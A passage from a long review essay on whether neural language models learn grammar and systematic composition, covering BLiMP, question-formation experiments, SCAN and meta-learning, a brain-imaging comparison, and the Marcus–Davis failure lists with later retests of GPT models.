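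Warstadt and colleagues also retrained the smaller networks on different amounts of text, from about 125,000 words to 83 million. They estimated that, if progress continued at the same rate, these networks would need well over 10²⁰ words to match people on the hardest phenomena, more than ten billion times the amount of text GPT-2 was trained on. Their own table gave reason to doubt this estimate. At the measured rate, training Transformer-XL on as much text as GPT-2 should raise its island score by roughly two and a half points, but GPT-2 scored 22 points higher than Transformer-XL. The comparison is rough, because the models differ in other ways and GPT-2 was trained on web pages instead of Wikipedia. But the researchers themselves suspected that the true curve was S-shaped and only looked straight at small scale, and extending a straight line across twelve orders of magnitude could not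 give a reliable estimate.

A better objection is to the test itself. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023), Héctor Vázquez Martínez and colleagues complain that its templates often produce implausible sentences with little structural variety. The pairs do not control for how common each run of words is, and a simple counting model does fairly well on some of the sets. Warstadt and colleagues were also wary of reading too much into a good score. They found that every model did reasonably well on pairs where the bad sentence was a "wh" question missing a gap, but failed on pairs where the bad sentence had a gap it should not have. Someone who knew how question words and gaps go together would get both right. A high score on one contrast may only reflect familiar phrases, so decent evidence of a rule comes from high scores on a range of related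 contrasts.

### Which rule networks learn for questions

Agreement tests and minimal pairs show what a network has learned from natural text, which may well contain examples that distinguish the correct rule from a simpler one. Experiments on yes/no questions leave those examples out of the training data to test whether a network will move the main clause's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence.

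McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, invented a miniature English of 66 words, with sentences like "the newt who will sleep can confuse my yak". They trained recurrent networks to copy statements or turn them into questions. Statements like the one about the newt appeared only in the copying task, so no question in training showed whether the right rule was based on sentence structure or word order. The researchers then had the networks turn these statements into questions and looked at the first word. "Can" meant that the network had learned the structural rule, and "will" meant that it had learned the word-order rule.

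Most of the networks learned the word-order rule, as Futrell and Mahowald say, but their summary leaves out the exception that McCoy and colleagues stressed. McCoy and colleagues tried six network designs, with 100 random starting points each. The LSTMs and the plain form of a related design, the GRU, mostly chose the first auxiliary. But a GRU with attention, which could look back at each word of the statement, strongly preferred the main clause's auxiliary. Nobody had built a grammatical rule into it, and McCoy and colleagues concluded that a learner doesn't need one built in. Still, no design got more than about 13% of the held-back questions entirely right. The GRU with attention made some mistakes that children make ("could his newt who can giggle could swim") and others that nobody has recorded in children ("could his newt who giggle could swim").

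Two years later the same researchers were more pessimistic. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), McCoy, Frank and Linzen added a second task, changing past tense to present, and trained over 3,500 networks. Only networks that received each sentence already divided into its correct phrases learned the structural rule in both tasks. The researchers suggested that a learner may need such structure built into its design to generalise as people do, at least if it learns only from text. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), Jackson Petty and Robert Frank found that transformers also strongly preferred word-order rules. They attributed the transformer's success on grammar tests mainly to its enormous training sets.

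All three studies trained networks to turn statements into questions, and scored only their predictions for the words of the question. A language model has to predict every word, including the words of the statement. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, tested whether this difference matters. They trained small transformers under five objectives, on the 2020 question data (50,000 conversions and 50,000 copies) and on four other tasks. Only the language-modelling objective consistently produced the structural rule. Murty and colleagues had reported in 2023 that transformers trained with this objective switch to the rule late, long after they get every training example right.

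To explain the result, Ahuja and colleagues compared two grammars that could have produced the training sentences, one built from phrases and one that strings words together in order. Bayes' rule weighs such hypotheses:

P(grammar | sentences) ∝ P(sentences | grammar) × P(grammar)

The first factor on the right is higher for a grammar that makes the observed sentences likely, and the second is higher for a short grammar. A grammar with phrases can describe "the newt by the yak" once and use the description for subjects and objects alike, where a word-order grammar has to repeat the description. On the agreement task that the researchers analysed, the phrase grammar scored higher, and the transformers generalised by structure. They also found a case where the word-order grammar scored higher, and there the transformers failed to generalise by structure. The match is a correlation over a few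 artificial data sets, but it suggests that a learner that must account for whole sentences, and prefers simple accounts, can arrive at structural rules on its own.

This undermines the 2020 suggestion that the structure has to be in the network's design. The successful learner still has a preference that did not come from the data, but it is a general preference for short descriptions, which helps in learning almost anything, not just language. The evidence is limited because the sentences came from a small, tidy grammar. Real speech has interruptions, fragments and a vocabulary of thousands of words, so a structural description of it may not be as clearly the shortest.

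### Training on as much language as a child hears

Researchers can remove one difference between language models and children by training the models on roughly as much language as a child learns from. Teams compete to train such models in the BabyLM Challenge, and the organisers included the BLiMP pairs in the test.

In earlier experiments, Gulordava's networks and the LSTM in the BLiMP study each learned from around 80 million words, much closer to what a child hears growing up than GPT-2's 8 billion. That was enough to learn Italian agreement nearly as well as native speakers, but far from enough to learn English island constraints. These results fit the view that some grammar is easy to learn from modest amounts of text and some is not, at least for LSTMs.

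If a BabyLM entry learned island rules from about as many words as a child hears, the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument would fail for those rules, but we still wouldn't know how children learn them. McCoy and colleagues made this point about their own GRU in 2018, writing that people "could have such an innate constraint" even if the task doesn't require one. If the entry failed to learn the rules, that would prove even less, because a different network might succeed on the same text, as happened with agreement between 2016 and 2018.

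A model trained on as many words as a child hears may still be trained on different kinds of sentences. Wikipedia articles contain long sentences with clauses inside clauses, and people don't talk to toddlers like that. McCoy and colleagues had said they would move from artificial sentences to speech addressed to children, and Aditya Yedetore and colleagues reported such an experiment in 2023. Their networks did not arrive at the structural rule for forming questions. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) lists their study among several in which transformers tended towards rules based on word order or counting, although other researchers found that training on large amounts of natural text first can give a network a tendency to use structural rules. A child also sees what adults are talking about and can answer back, which a model trained on transcripts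 cannot do, so the networks' failure on child-directed speech is only weak evidence for the nativists.

### Asking models outright

In all these experiments researchers inferred a model's grammar from its probabilities. In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada instead asked three language models directly whether sentences were grammatical. They reported low accuracy, unstable answers and a bias towards saying yes. Jennifer Hu and colleagues replied in 2024 that language models agree with people on key grammatical constructions if one compares the probabilities they assign to sentences.

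Both findings can be correct, because the two methods measure different things. A model trained only to predict text assigns a probability to any sentence, and the grammar it has learned affects that probability whether or not it can answer questions about grammar. To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", the model has to treat the text as a question, know what linguists mean by "grammatical" (and not, say, "sensible" or "polite"), apply that notion to the sentence, and answer yes or no. It can go wrong at any of these steps. For example, a model that tends to continue questions with "yes" will accept ungrammatical sentences even if it gives them low probabilities. Futrell and Mahowald illustrate the difference with the sort of formal grammar that linguists write, which may describe English perfectly but can't answer questions.

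Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, adds evidence about how models become able to answer questions about grammar. He is not neutral, since he was one of Hu's co-authors. Base models, which have had only the first stage of training, seem unable to judge grammaticality when asked, even though their probabilities reflect it. In his group's preliminary tests, they could write an implausible sentence on request, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but struggled to write an ungrammatical or truly meaningless one. The ability to judge grammaticality appeared after further training on a fairly small set of instructions and answers that included no such judgements. This suggests that the later training taught the models to use knowledge they already had. Lupyan also notes that his five-year-old speaks fluently but can't say what makes a sentence ungrammatical.

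Dentella and colleagues' method still measures a real ability. Adults can usually reject a bad sentence when they see it alone, and linguists have built their discipline on such judgements. The probability method only compares two sentences, so a model can pass without having any threshold below which a sentence counts as wrong. Models' failure to give stable answers is evidence against the claim that they do everything people do with grammar. But probabilities are better evidence of whether they have learned the rules, for the same reason that psychologists watch what small children say and do instead of asking them to judge sentences.

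Newer models have done much better when asked to judge sentences. Lupyan reports that GPT-4 was better than people at judging whether sentences are grammatical by the normative standard. In a 2025 study summarised in the UNC course slides *Busting Language Myths* (2025), Zhuang Qiu, Xufeng Duan and Zhenguang Cai asked ChatGPT about more than 2,000 sentences, and its answers correlated significantly with those of both linguists and laypeople. But on some pairs of sentences, people chose correctly about 90% of the time and ChatGPT about 10%. One such pair was "The teacher and principal spoke together after class" and "The teacher spoke together after class". Most of these tasks involved comparing sentences or rating how acceptable they were, and a reviewer of the study pointed out that spotting an error in ordinary prose is a different task.

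In an informal experiment, Lupyan asked people and GPT-5 to write sentences that were grammatical but as meaningless as possible. Raters found the two sets about equally meaningless and could not reliably tell which sentences the model had written. Chomsky distinguished grammar from meaning in 1957, and a model can now write sentences that illustrate the distinction on request. But the experiment can't establish how reliably newer models judge difficult sentences. Even perfect judgments would not settle what models know about grammar when they write ordinary text, because, as Futrell and Mahowald point out, a model might use an entirely different system to answer questions about grammar.

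## Whether neural networks can combine known parts in new ways, 2018 to 2026

In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded that neural networks be systematic, meaning that a network that understands "John loves the girl" should also understand "the girl loves John". A network can lack this ability and still prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Early experiments on systematicity gave mixed results. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) lists a 1998 study in which networks did not always handle new pairs of familiar items, and two studies, from 2007 and 2009, in which small recurrent networks did behave systematically. The networks of the 2010s could translate between languages, so researchers had reason to test for systematicity again.

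### "Jump twice"

Brenden Lake of New York University and Marco Baroni, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, built a test in which everything but the combining is easy. In SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*, a network translates commands in a tiny English into sequences of actions. The language has 13 words and allows 20,910 commands. "Jump" becomes JUMP, "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "opposite" makes the agent turn twice before it acts. A learner who has found the rules can work out a command it has never met, such as "jump opposite left after walk twice":

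1. "Walk twice" means doing "walk" two times, so it becomes WALK WALK.
2. "Jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP.
3. "After" puts the second part first, so the answer is WALK WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP.

Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions of the recurrent networks then used for translation, in which one network reads the command and another writes the actions. First they trained them on a random 80% of the commands and tested them on the rest. The best version got 99.8% right. Another version reached about 93% after seeing only 4% of the commands, so the networks were not simply memorising whole commands.

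Then they trained the networks on "jump" only on its own, and on every possible command with "walk", "run" and "look". The best network got 1.2% right when tested on commands such as "jump twice".

When they held back "turn left" in the same way, the best network got 90.3% right. It did better than with "jump" because the action LTURN also appears in the answers to commands like "walk left", so the network had plenty of practice at using it among other actions. In training, it had only ever produced JUMP alone. Yet in a typical run of one of the good networks, all 45 errors were on commands that joined plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", the kind of gap that Fodor and Pylyshyn had predicted.

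The networks also did badly on commands that needed more actions than any in training, getting at most 20.8% right, although every word was familiar. Lake and Baroni found a similar weakness in a small English-to-French translation model. After seeing "I am daxy" and its translation a thousand times, it could translate only one of eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy".

The "jump" test may be unfair, though. In the training data, "jump" is always the whole command, so a network that learns that "jump" is used only by itself has learned something true of its data. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) gives this explanation of the failure. Marcus's network, trained only on even numbers, had the same problem. Nothing tells the network that "jump" is the same sort of word as "walk". People know this from years of learning verbs,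 but these networks started from random weights.

Lake and Baroni saw the objection and added some commands with "jump" to the training set. With eight of these commands, the network got 38.3% of the other "jump" commands right, and with 32 it got 88.4%. The network could learn how "jump" behaves, but gradually, whereas a person who had grasped the rule would need one example or none.

Other researchers doubted that SCAN measured the right thing. *Jump to better conclusions* argues that a network can do well on it without strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), a follow-up to the SCAN paper, tested networks on new combinations of words they had already seen in other combinations, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), this turned up considerably more evidence of generalisation, but the researchers still concluded that the networks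 had not learned to combine parts by rule. Roberto Dessì and Baroni reported in 2019 that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. Networks that processed syntax and semantics separately also did substantially better on SCAN. That result challenged Fodor and Pylyshyn less, because the designers had built in a separation that the symbolic view would recommend.

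Lake and Baroni wrote that combining known parts in new ways was "still beyond the grasp of state-of-the-art neural networks". That was a fair description of standard networks with standard training. They didn't say it would stay true, and one remedy they proposed was to train a network on many small learning problems governed by similar rules, so that it would have to become good at learning rules.

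### Practice at learning new words

Six years later they tried this remedy and compared the result with people. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (*Nature*, 2023), Lake and Baroni first tested 25 people recruited online on an invented language. "Dax" meant a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. Other words were functions. "Fep" repeated the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. "Kiki" swapped what stood on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" meant a blue circle followed by a red one. The participants had to work out the meanings from 14 examples and then interpret 10 new phrases. They gave exactly the right answer 80.7% of the time, and 72.5% of the time when the answer was longer than any they had studied.

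The network was an ordinary transformer with about 1.4 million weights, far fewer than commercial models have. It trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In one episode "dax" might be a colour and in the next a function. Each time, the network received some worked examples and a new phrase to interpret, and an algorithm adjusted its weights according to how well it did. Because the meaning of "dax" kept changing, memorising it was useless, and the network had to learn how to get word meanings from a few examples and combine them. For the test, Lake and Baroni froze the weights and gave the network the language that the people had learned, which they had kept out of its training.

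Lake and Baroni ran the training ten times, and the most systematic of the ten networks was always correct when it gave its most probable response. When they sampled from its range of responses, it was right 82.4% of the time, and 77.8% of the time on longer answers, close to the human figures. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, sometimes treating every word as a colour and answering with one circle per word.

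This resemblance in the errors is less impressive than it looks, because Lake and Baroni replaced some correct answers in the training episodes with typical human mistakes, at about the rate people made them. They also compared the network with a symbolic model that was given the true grammar and the same human biases. The two predicted people's responses in this task about equally well. The network did better in a second task, where 29 other people guessed the meanings of unknown phrases without any examples, but for that task it had trained on other participants' guesses.

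Lake and Baroni also went back to SCAN, this time shuffling meanings among words of the same type from one episode to the next. On the "jump" test, a transformer trained this way got 0.22% of commands wrong, while the same transformer with ordinary training got 99.27% wrong. The improvement therefore came from the training rather than the newer network design.

### Refutation or concession

Lake and Baroni's 2023 result bears differently on Fodor and Pylyshyn's various claims. It is a counterexample to the claim that a network can't be systematic unless somebody builds symbols into it. Lake and Baroni added no symbolic machinery, and nobody designed the network's internal representations.

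But Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that nothing in the nature of a network makes it systematic, and Lake and Baroni's own figures support this. A transformer given ordinary training failed almost completely, and they write that systematicity came from the data and was not inherent in the design. In that sense they grant that special training is needed.

If the human mind is systematic by design, a network that needs 100,000 lessons to become systematic is a poor model of it. Lake and Baroni think that practice may matter for people too, since children are not born able to compose functions as adults do and get better at learning words as they grow. They admit that no child goes through anything like their training procedure. They also found that people are not perfectly systematic. Participants' mistakes had a pattern, because a symbolic model with human biases predicted their responses much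 better than one that made only random slips. This makes Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an explanation of *perfect* systematicity less pressing, but it doesn't answer their fallback argument that a successful network must be implementing a symbolic system.

The result is also narrower than the *Nature* paper's opening claim to have "successfully" addressed the challenge might suggest. The specially trained network got everything wrong on SCAN's test of longer sequences and on three types of new sentence structure in COGS, a test that asks for the logical form of English sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn discussed the ability to handle ever longer and more complex sentences, which they called productivity, in the same 1988 paper. Lake and Baroni conclude that their method works on a new problem when training has made that kind of problem familiar. They had not tried it on the full complexity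 of a natural language.

Others have since got similar results from the same kind of training. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a network that had practised on many tasks could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from its examples. Like people, it learned better when examples of the same kind were grouped together than when they were mixed.

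### Large language models

None of these networks was a large language model, but Lake and Baroni ran preliminary tests on GPT-4 and wrote that systematicity was "still a challenge, or at the very least an open question" for it. James Devitt wrote more bluntly in New York University's announcement that both the people and the small network had outperformed ChatGPT and GPT-4. Baroni said in the same announcement that such models still struggled with this kind of generalisation, "though they have gotten better in recent years".

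This observation concerns models from 2023 and was made before developers began training models to reason at length. Claude Opus 4.6's answer about "glarts" successfully used a new word in a new combination, but that was a single prompt. Running SCAN again on a current model would not tell us much, because its commands and answers have been public since 2017 and are probably in the model's training text. The test Lake and Baroni gave people is better suited, because a researcher can make up new words and rules for every trial.

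There is also reason to expect large models to differ from the networks of 2018. Web text contains many passages that introduce a new term and then use it, and a model trained on that text has to predict the words that follow. This is a less controlled version of Lake and Baroni's episodes, and it may teach some of the same skill. They suggested mixing their episodes into a large model's ordinary training, which would be one way to test how much more the model could improve.

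### The cameraman and the director

*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, *eLife*, October 2026) addresses the explanatory question of whether language models represent sentences as the brain does. The first author, James Fodor, is not the Jerry Fodor of 1988. The researchers wrote 108 sentences in six sets of 18. The sentences in a set share most of their words but not always their meaning. For example, one set includes "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and a sentence in which the director brings the cameraman to the equipment.

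Thirty people read the sentences in a powerful (7-tesla) brain scanner. For each pair of sentences, the researchers calculated how similar the patterns of brain activity were. They did the same for the models. A transformer turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, so they measured how similar the two lists were. They then correlated the similarities in brain activity with those from each model, allowing for sentence length.

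Across all 5,778 pairs, every approach matched the brain to some extent, and the transformers did no better than a crude model that averages the meanings of the words and ignores their order. The sentences in most pairs are about different things, so the words alone are enough to tell them apart. An earlier study reached the related conclusion stated in its title, *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*.

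The important comparison is among the 918 pairs within the same set:

| Approach | Match with brain activity | Match with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word meanings | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.661 |
| Graph of the sentence's meaning | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Word meanings sorted by role | 0.070 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4, asked for a rating | not tested | 0.838 |

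A perfect match would be 1. The negative figures arise because a model treats sentences with swapped roles as nearly the same, while the brain treats them as rather different. About 500 other people rated online how similar the sentences were in meaning. Transformers again rated the swapped sentences as more alike than people did, although here they did nearly as well as the best purpose-built models. GPT-4, when asked to rate the pairs, agreed with people better than any of these models.

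The researchers conclude that transformers don't combine information about who did what to whom into an overall representation of the sentence in the way the brain does, and that human-like behaviour therefore doesn't imply human-like representations. They say explicitly that their results do not show that transformers lack this information. Other work finds it inside transformers, and GPT-4's ratings would be hard to explain without it.

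That conclusion is reasonable, but the brain data are weak evidence for it. All the correlations are small. People's similarity ratings had about zero correlation with the brain activity, so by this measure human judgement is also a poor guide to how human brains represent sentences. The researchers call this surprising and suggest that the tasks were too different, since the raters compared sentences side by side while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. They also acknowledge that they used few sentences with similar structures and looked at a single three-second stretch of brain activity for each.

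The choice of models also limits the result. The researchers examined eight transformers, but the main figure averages five. A reviewer of the 2025 preprint, *When word order matters*, objected to averaging models with different designs and training. The published version averages their scores rather than their representations, which meets part of the objection, but the average hides a positive match for one of the five, DefSent, in the main analysis. Most of the eight models were built to produce a single summary of a sentence, and the largest recent design, Llama 3, was the version with 8 billion weights. The study could not examine GPT-4's internals. It used GPT-4 to label the words that name the doer, the action and the thing acted on, which the approach that fitted the brain best needs to know.

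## Lists of language model failures and how later models did on them, 2019 to 2026

Researchers who tested grammar or used SCAN generated thousands of test items from templates. Most of the failures that the public heard about came instead from sceptics who typed a few lines into a model and published its output. The best-known lists of these failures are by Gary Marcus, often with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. Several people have tried the same lines on newer models, but they disagree about what a later success proves.

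### Trophies, cookies and Mykonos

In October 2019 Marcus pointed out on Twitter that GPT-2 could not keep count of things. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said this was a quirk of numbers, which the network had not been specifically trained on. So Marcus also tested it on objects, places, causes and medical advice, and in January 2020 he published the results as *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in The Gradient, an online magazine.

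GPT-2 only continues text, so each test is the beginning of a passage. It continued "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", which impressed Marcus, because nobody had given it a table of places and languages. He also credited it with writing fluently and staying on topic. But when given a prompt in which every person in Springfield loves Susan and Peter lives there, GPT-2 continued that Peter "didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight". On different attempts, it gave Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic" as the language a man from Delphi most likely spoke. It scored about 20.6% on Marcus's own pilot benchmark.

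Marcus treated GPT-2 as an experiment on the view, associated with John Locke, that a mind needs hardly any inborn structure and gets its knowledge from experience. He wrote that the experiment had "so far" failed despite enormous amounts of data and computation, so it was time to consider investing in different approaches. Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had said that, given the data and the computation, GPT-2 would "do amazing things". They disagreed about whether a larger model of the same kind would correct the errors they both saw in GPT-2.

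In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander tried nine of the failed prompts on the latest GPT-3. Alexander (2022), in *My Bet*, gives the answers:

| Prompt, shortened | GPT-2 | GPT-3 in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another | "five trophies" | three |
| Four plates with one cookie on each | 24 cookies | 4 |
| Keys left at a pub; "My keys are now" | "on that old genie" | "in my purse" |
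| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving | "6-8 drops of beer" | a third of a litre of water |
| Drink hydrochloric acid by the bottle and you will | "get sick of it fast" | die |
| Drop an anvil on your foot and it will | "cramp up" | bleed |
| Grew up in Mykonos, speaks fluent | Creole | Greek |
| Grew up in Trenton, speaks fluent | Spanish | Spanish |
| Grew up in Hamburg, speaks fluent | English | German |

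Alexander counted between five and seven of the nine as right. He thought that "Spanish" was a good answer for Trenton, because Americans seldom tell each other that they speak fluent English. When he changed the prompt to end with the person's first language being "most likely", GPT-3's output was English. The prompt about the keys had a similar problem, because "now" suggests that they have moved. When he asked directly where the keys were, GPT-3's output was that they were on the table in the bar.

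In both cases the original prompt didn't make clear whether the model should solve a problem or continue a story, and a program trained to continue text will often continue the story. An early retest, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, addressed this by starting the prompt with a scene in which Stephen Hawking correctly answers the user's simple questions. GPT-3 then succeeded on all the GPT-2 prompts tested.

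Alexander concluded that making models larger fixes such blunders, but size was not the only difference between the models he compared. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2, and the version he used had also been trained further to follow instructions.

### 157 tests of GPT-3

OpenAI did not give Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so Douglas Summers-Stay, who had access, ran their tests in August 2020. He ran almost all of the roughly 80 prompts twice, once at a setting that always gives the most probable continuation and once with some randomness. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) prints all 157 answers with their grades. Marcus and Davis counted 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

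The most quoted failure came from a prompt in which a thirsty person with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." When the teaspoon held bleach, GPT-3 wrote that the drinker went to hospital, not that they died. Marcus thought the wording made grape juice sound like a poison, which is plausible, since stories that mention a careless mixture and a blocked nose usually end badly. If so, GPT-3 followed the usual course of such a story and failed to account for grape juice being harmless.

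Other answers depended on the setting used to generate them. In one prompt, a guest stirred lemonade with a cigarette. In the most probable continuation, the butt got stuck in the glass, an answer Marcus and Davis judged acceptable. The continuation from the other setting went on to describe the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

Some of the grades are debatable. In one prompt, a diner with no spoon tries to drink cold soup with his eyeglasses. GPT-3 had him ask his neighbour to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the diner was already behaving oddly, so ordinary manners are a poor standard for judging the continuation.

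Marcus and Davis call their totals "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game handled reasonably and kept no record of how many there were, so the 45% success rate doesn't measure how often GPT-3 showed common sense. One version of GPT-3 had failed every prompt on the list, but another got nearly half of the runs right, which is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from any single failure. Marcus and Davis warned other researchers not to use the list as a benchmark.

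In the accompanying article in *MIT Technology Review*, they nevertheless concluded that GPT-3 was a "fluent spouter of bullshit" and not a reliable guide to the world. The list's few dozen plain errors support the point about reliability, but they can't be used to estimate how often GPT-3 made such errors.

### The retests of 2022 and 2023

Alexander also tried six of the GPT-3 failures on the newer version and scored it 4.5 out of 6. The newer version now described the grape juice as harmless. It suggested removing the legs of a wide dining table to get it through a doorway, whereas the older model had suggested sawing a door in half. It still had a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court, but added that this was not normally appropriate.

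Davis and Marcus (2022) then reran the whole list in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* and reported 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers in 80 tests. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, a difference that chance could explain with samples of this size. They found the answers less bizarre and the errors subtler. When rain had soaked the flour, the 2020 model's answer was to dry it out, while the 2022 model's more sensible answer was to buy more. But some answers had got worse. When six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-3 correctly counted seven in 2020 but counted five in 2022.

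They also found a flaw in Alexander's method. He had tested only prompts that the old model got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. A model's new score depends on both:

new score = (share the old model got right × share of those still right) + (share it got wrong × share of those now right)

Alexander measured only the last of these four quantities, and got 75%. If that figure held for the whole list, an overall score of 50% would mean that the new model had kept only about a fifth of the old one's successes, which is hard to believe. It is more likely that his six prompts were not typical of the list, that he graded more generously, or both.

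Marcus replied to Alexander in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022). He accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given prompt correctly since GPT-2, but saw "zero qualitative change", because they still lacked an internal model of the world. He wrote that it mattered whether the general kinds of failure could be reproduced, not whether particular prompts still failed. He gave a new example, a prompt that Davis had used: "Sally's cow died yesterday. When will the cow be alive again?" Told to think step by step, GPT-3 answered that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so Sally's cow would be alive again in nine months.

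Davis published more failures of this kind in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022). He calls them "somewhat cherry-picked" and says he left out about ten versions of one story that GPT-3 had got right. Most people who share a model's mistakes online don't disclose this kind of selection.

Marcus also offered Alexander a bet. If OpenAI gave Marcus and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and it was basically the same design with more data, they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he expected the same. In a further reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, Marcus called the offer a "sucker bet". He could hardly have lost, since even a model that was right 99% of the time would make plenty of errors in a day of determined testing. In the same essay he set a more demanding test, promising to post a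 video admitting he was wrong if a GPT-10 that was merely a bigger GPT-3 could watch whole films, answer subtle questions about the characters and tell viewers when to laugh. Developers have since added so much besides size that nobody is likely to build such a model.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. That year a forum user gave it all 15 prompts from Alexander's article, nine from the GPT-2 list and six from the GPT-3 list, and asked it to complete each in 50 words or fewer. By the user's count, it got every one right.

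Steven Pinker doubted that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis found in the one before. His reason, given in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, was that huge training sets can at best make up for the lack of a world model. On these 15 prompts, his doubt turned out wrong. He also said that success would not show that human language works like a GPT or that general intelligence was near, and a score on 15 prompts has no bearing on either point.

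### Fried eggs for breakfast

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and his colleague David Bender (not the linguist Emily Bender) asked GPT-3 questions that have no sensible answer. *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, his June 2022 article in *The Economist*, included several of them. Asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, GPT-3 answered toast and fruit. Asked when Egypt was transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it answered October 13, 2017. Hofstadter called it "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it did not know that it didn't know. He wrote that there were "no concepts" behind the answers, only a vast store of text.

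*Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* added an instruction telling GPT-3 to answer "yo be real" to nonsense and to answer real questions normally, and took the results as evidence against Hofstadter. It argues that GPT-3 imitates whatever kind of text it seems to be in. In an ordinary list of questions, each question gets an answer, and once the model has given one silly answer, that answer is part of the text it continues.

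Readers who tried new questions got mixed results. One found that GPT-3 correctly answered "yo be real" to "How can a poppycock reveal its inner confabulation?" but gave the same reply when asked to name President Harding's great-grandparents, a sensible question with an obscure answer. Another reader asked the same questions with settings that search for a better answer. GPT-3 then mostly replied that there was no record of what the question asked about, such as an undersea tunnel from Madagascar to Africa.

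Another reader objected that the instruction makes the task much easier, and gave rough numbers. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds that a question is nonsense by the strength of the evidence in the question. If one question in 10,000 is nonsense, reaching 80% confidence that a given question is nonsense requires evidence about 40,000 times as likely to appear in a nonsense question as in a sensible one. If the instruction raises the starting probability to one in three, evidence eight times as likely is enough, and the odd pairing of "Obama" with "prime number" might supply it. The objection is sound. The results with the instruction showed that GPT-3 had some information that separates sense from nonsense, which contradicts Hofstadter's strongest wording, but they did not show that GPT-3 understood the questions. Hofstadter's first question, about the record for walking across the English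 Channel, was also not quite nonsense, because a man had once walked through the tunnel in about 11 hours.

The dispute over instructions mattered less once ChatGPT appeared later that year and users reported that it handled Hofstadter's questions correctly without special instructions.

Hofstadter had written that networks with senses and bodies might one day form flexible concepts, that consciousness was at least decades off, and that his record as a forecaster was poor. In 1979 he had guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, but in 1997 Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion. In a 2023 interview, quoted in part in the discussion of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he called the prospect of machines far more intelligent than people "terrifying" and said he thought about it every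 day. He had never expected a network whose signals run in only one direction to produce deep thinking. He also said the human mind was "not so mysterious" as he had believed when he wrote his books.

Douglas Hofstadter's change of mind was less sudden than it seemed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has worked with him, records that he told Google's engineers in 2014 that he was terrified. He had changed his mind about what such networks could become, but GPT-3's answers about eggs and bridges were as bad as he had said.

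### The bet over pictures

The argument also moved to image generators, which draw what a text describes. DALL-E 2, which OpenAI released in 2022, often included everything in a description but attached properties to the wrong things. In one case, it put lipstick meant for a fox on an astronaut. Marcus had written about this problem in an essay called *Horse Rides Astronaut*. The title reverses the familiar picture of an astronaut riding a horse, much as Fodor and Pylyshyn reversed "John loves the girl".

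Alexander expected better models to fix the problem within months. A commenter called Vitor replied that it came from the lack of an "actual internal world model" and that language models failed in the same way. In June 2022 they bet $100 on five scenes:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
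- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail
- an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

On June 1, 2025, the best generator would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. If the two sides disagreed, the writer known as Gwern would decide.

Three months later Alexander (2022), in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, claimed victory with Google's Imagen. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. His readers protested, and Edwin Chen, who ran a data-labelling company, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat. Alexander withdrew the claim. Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the full history:

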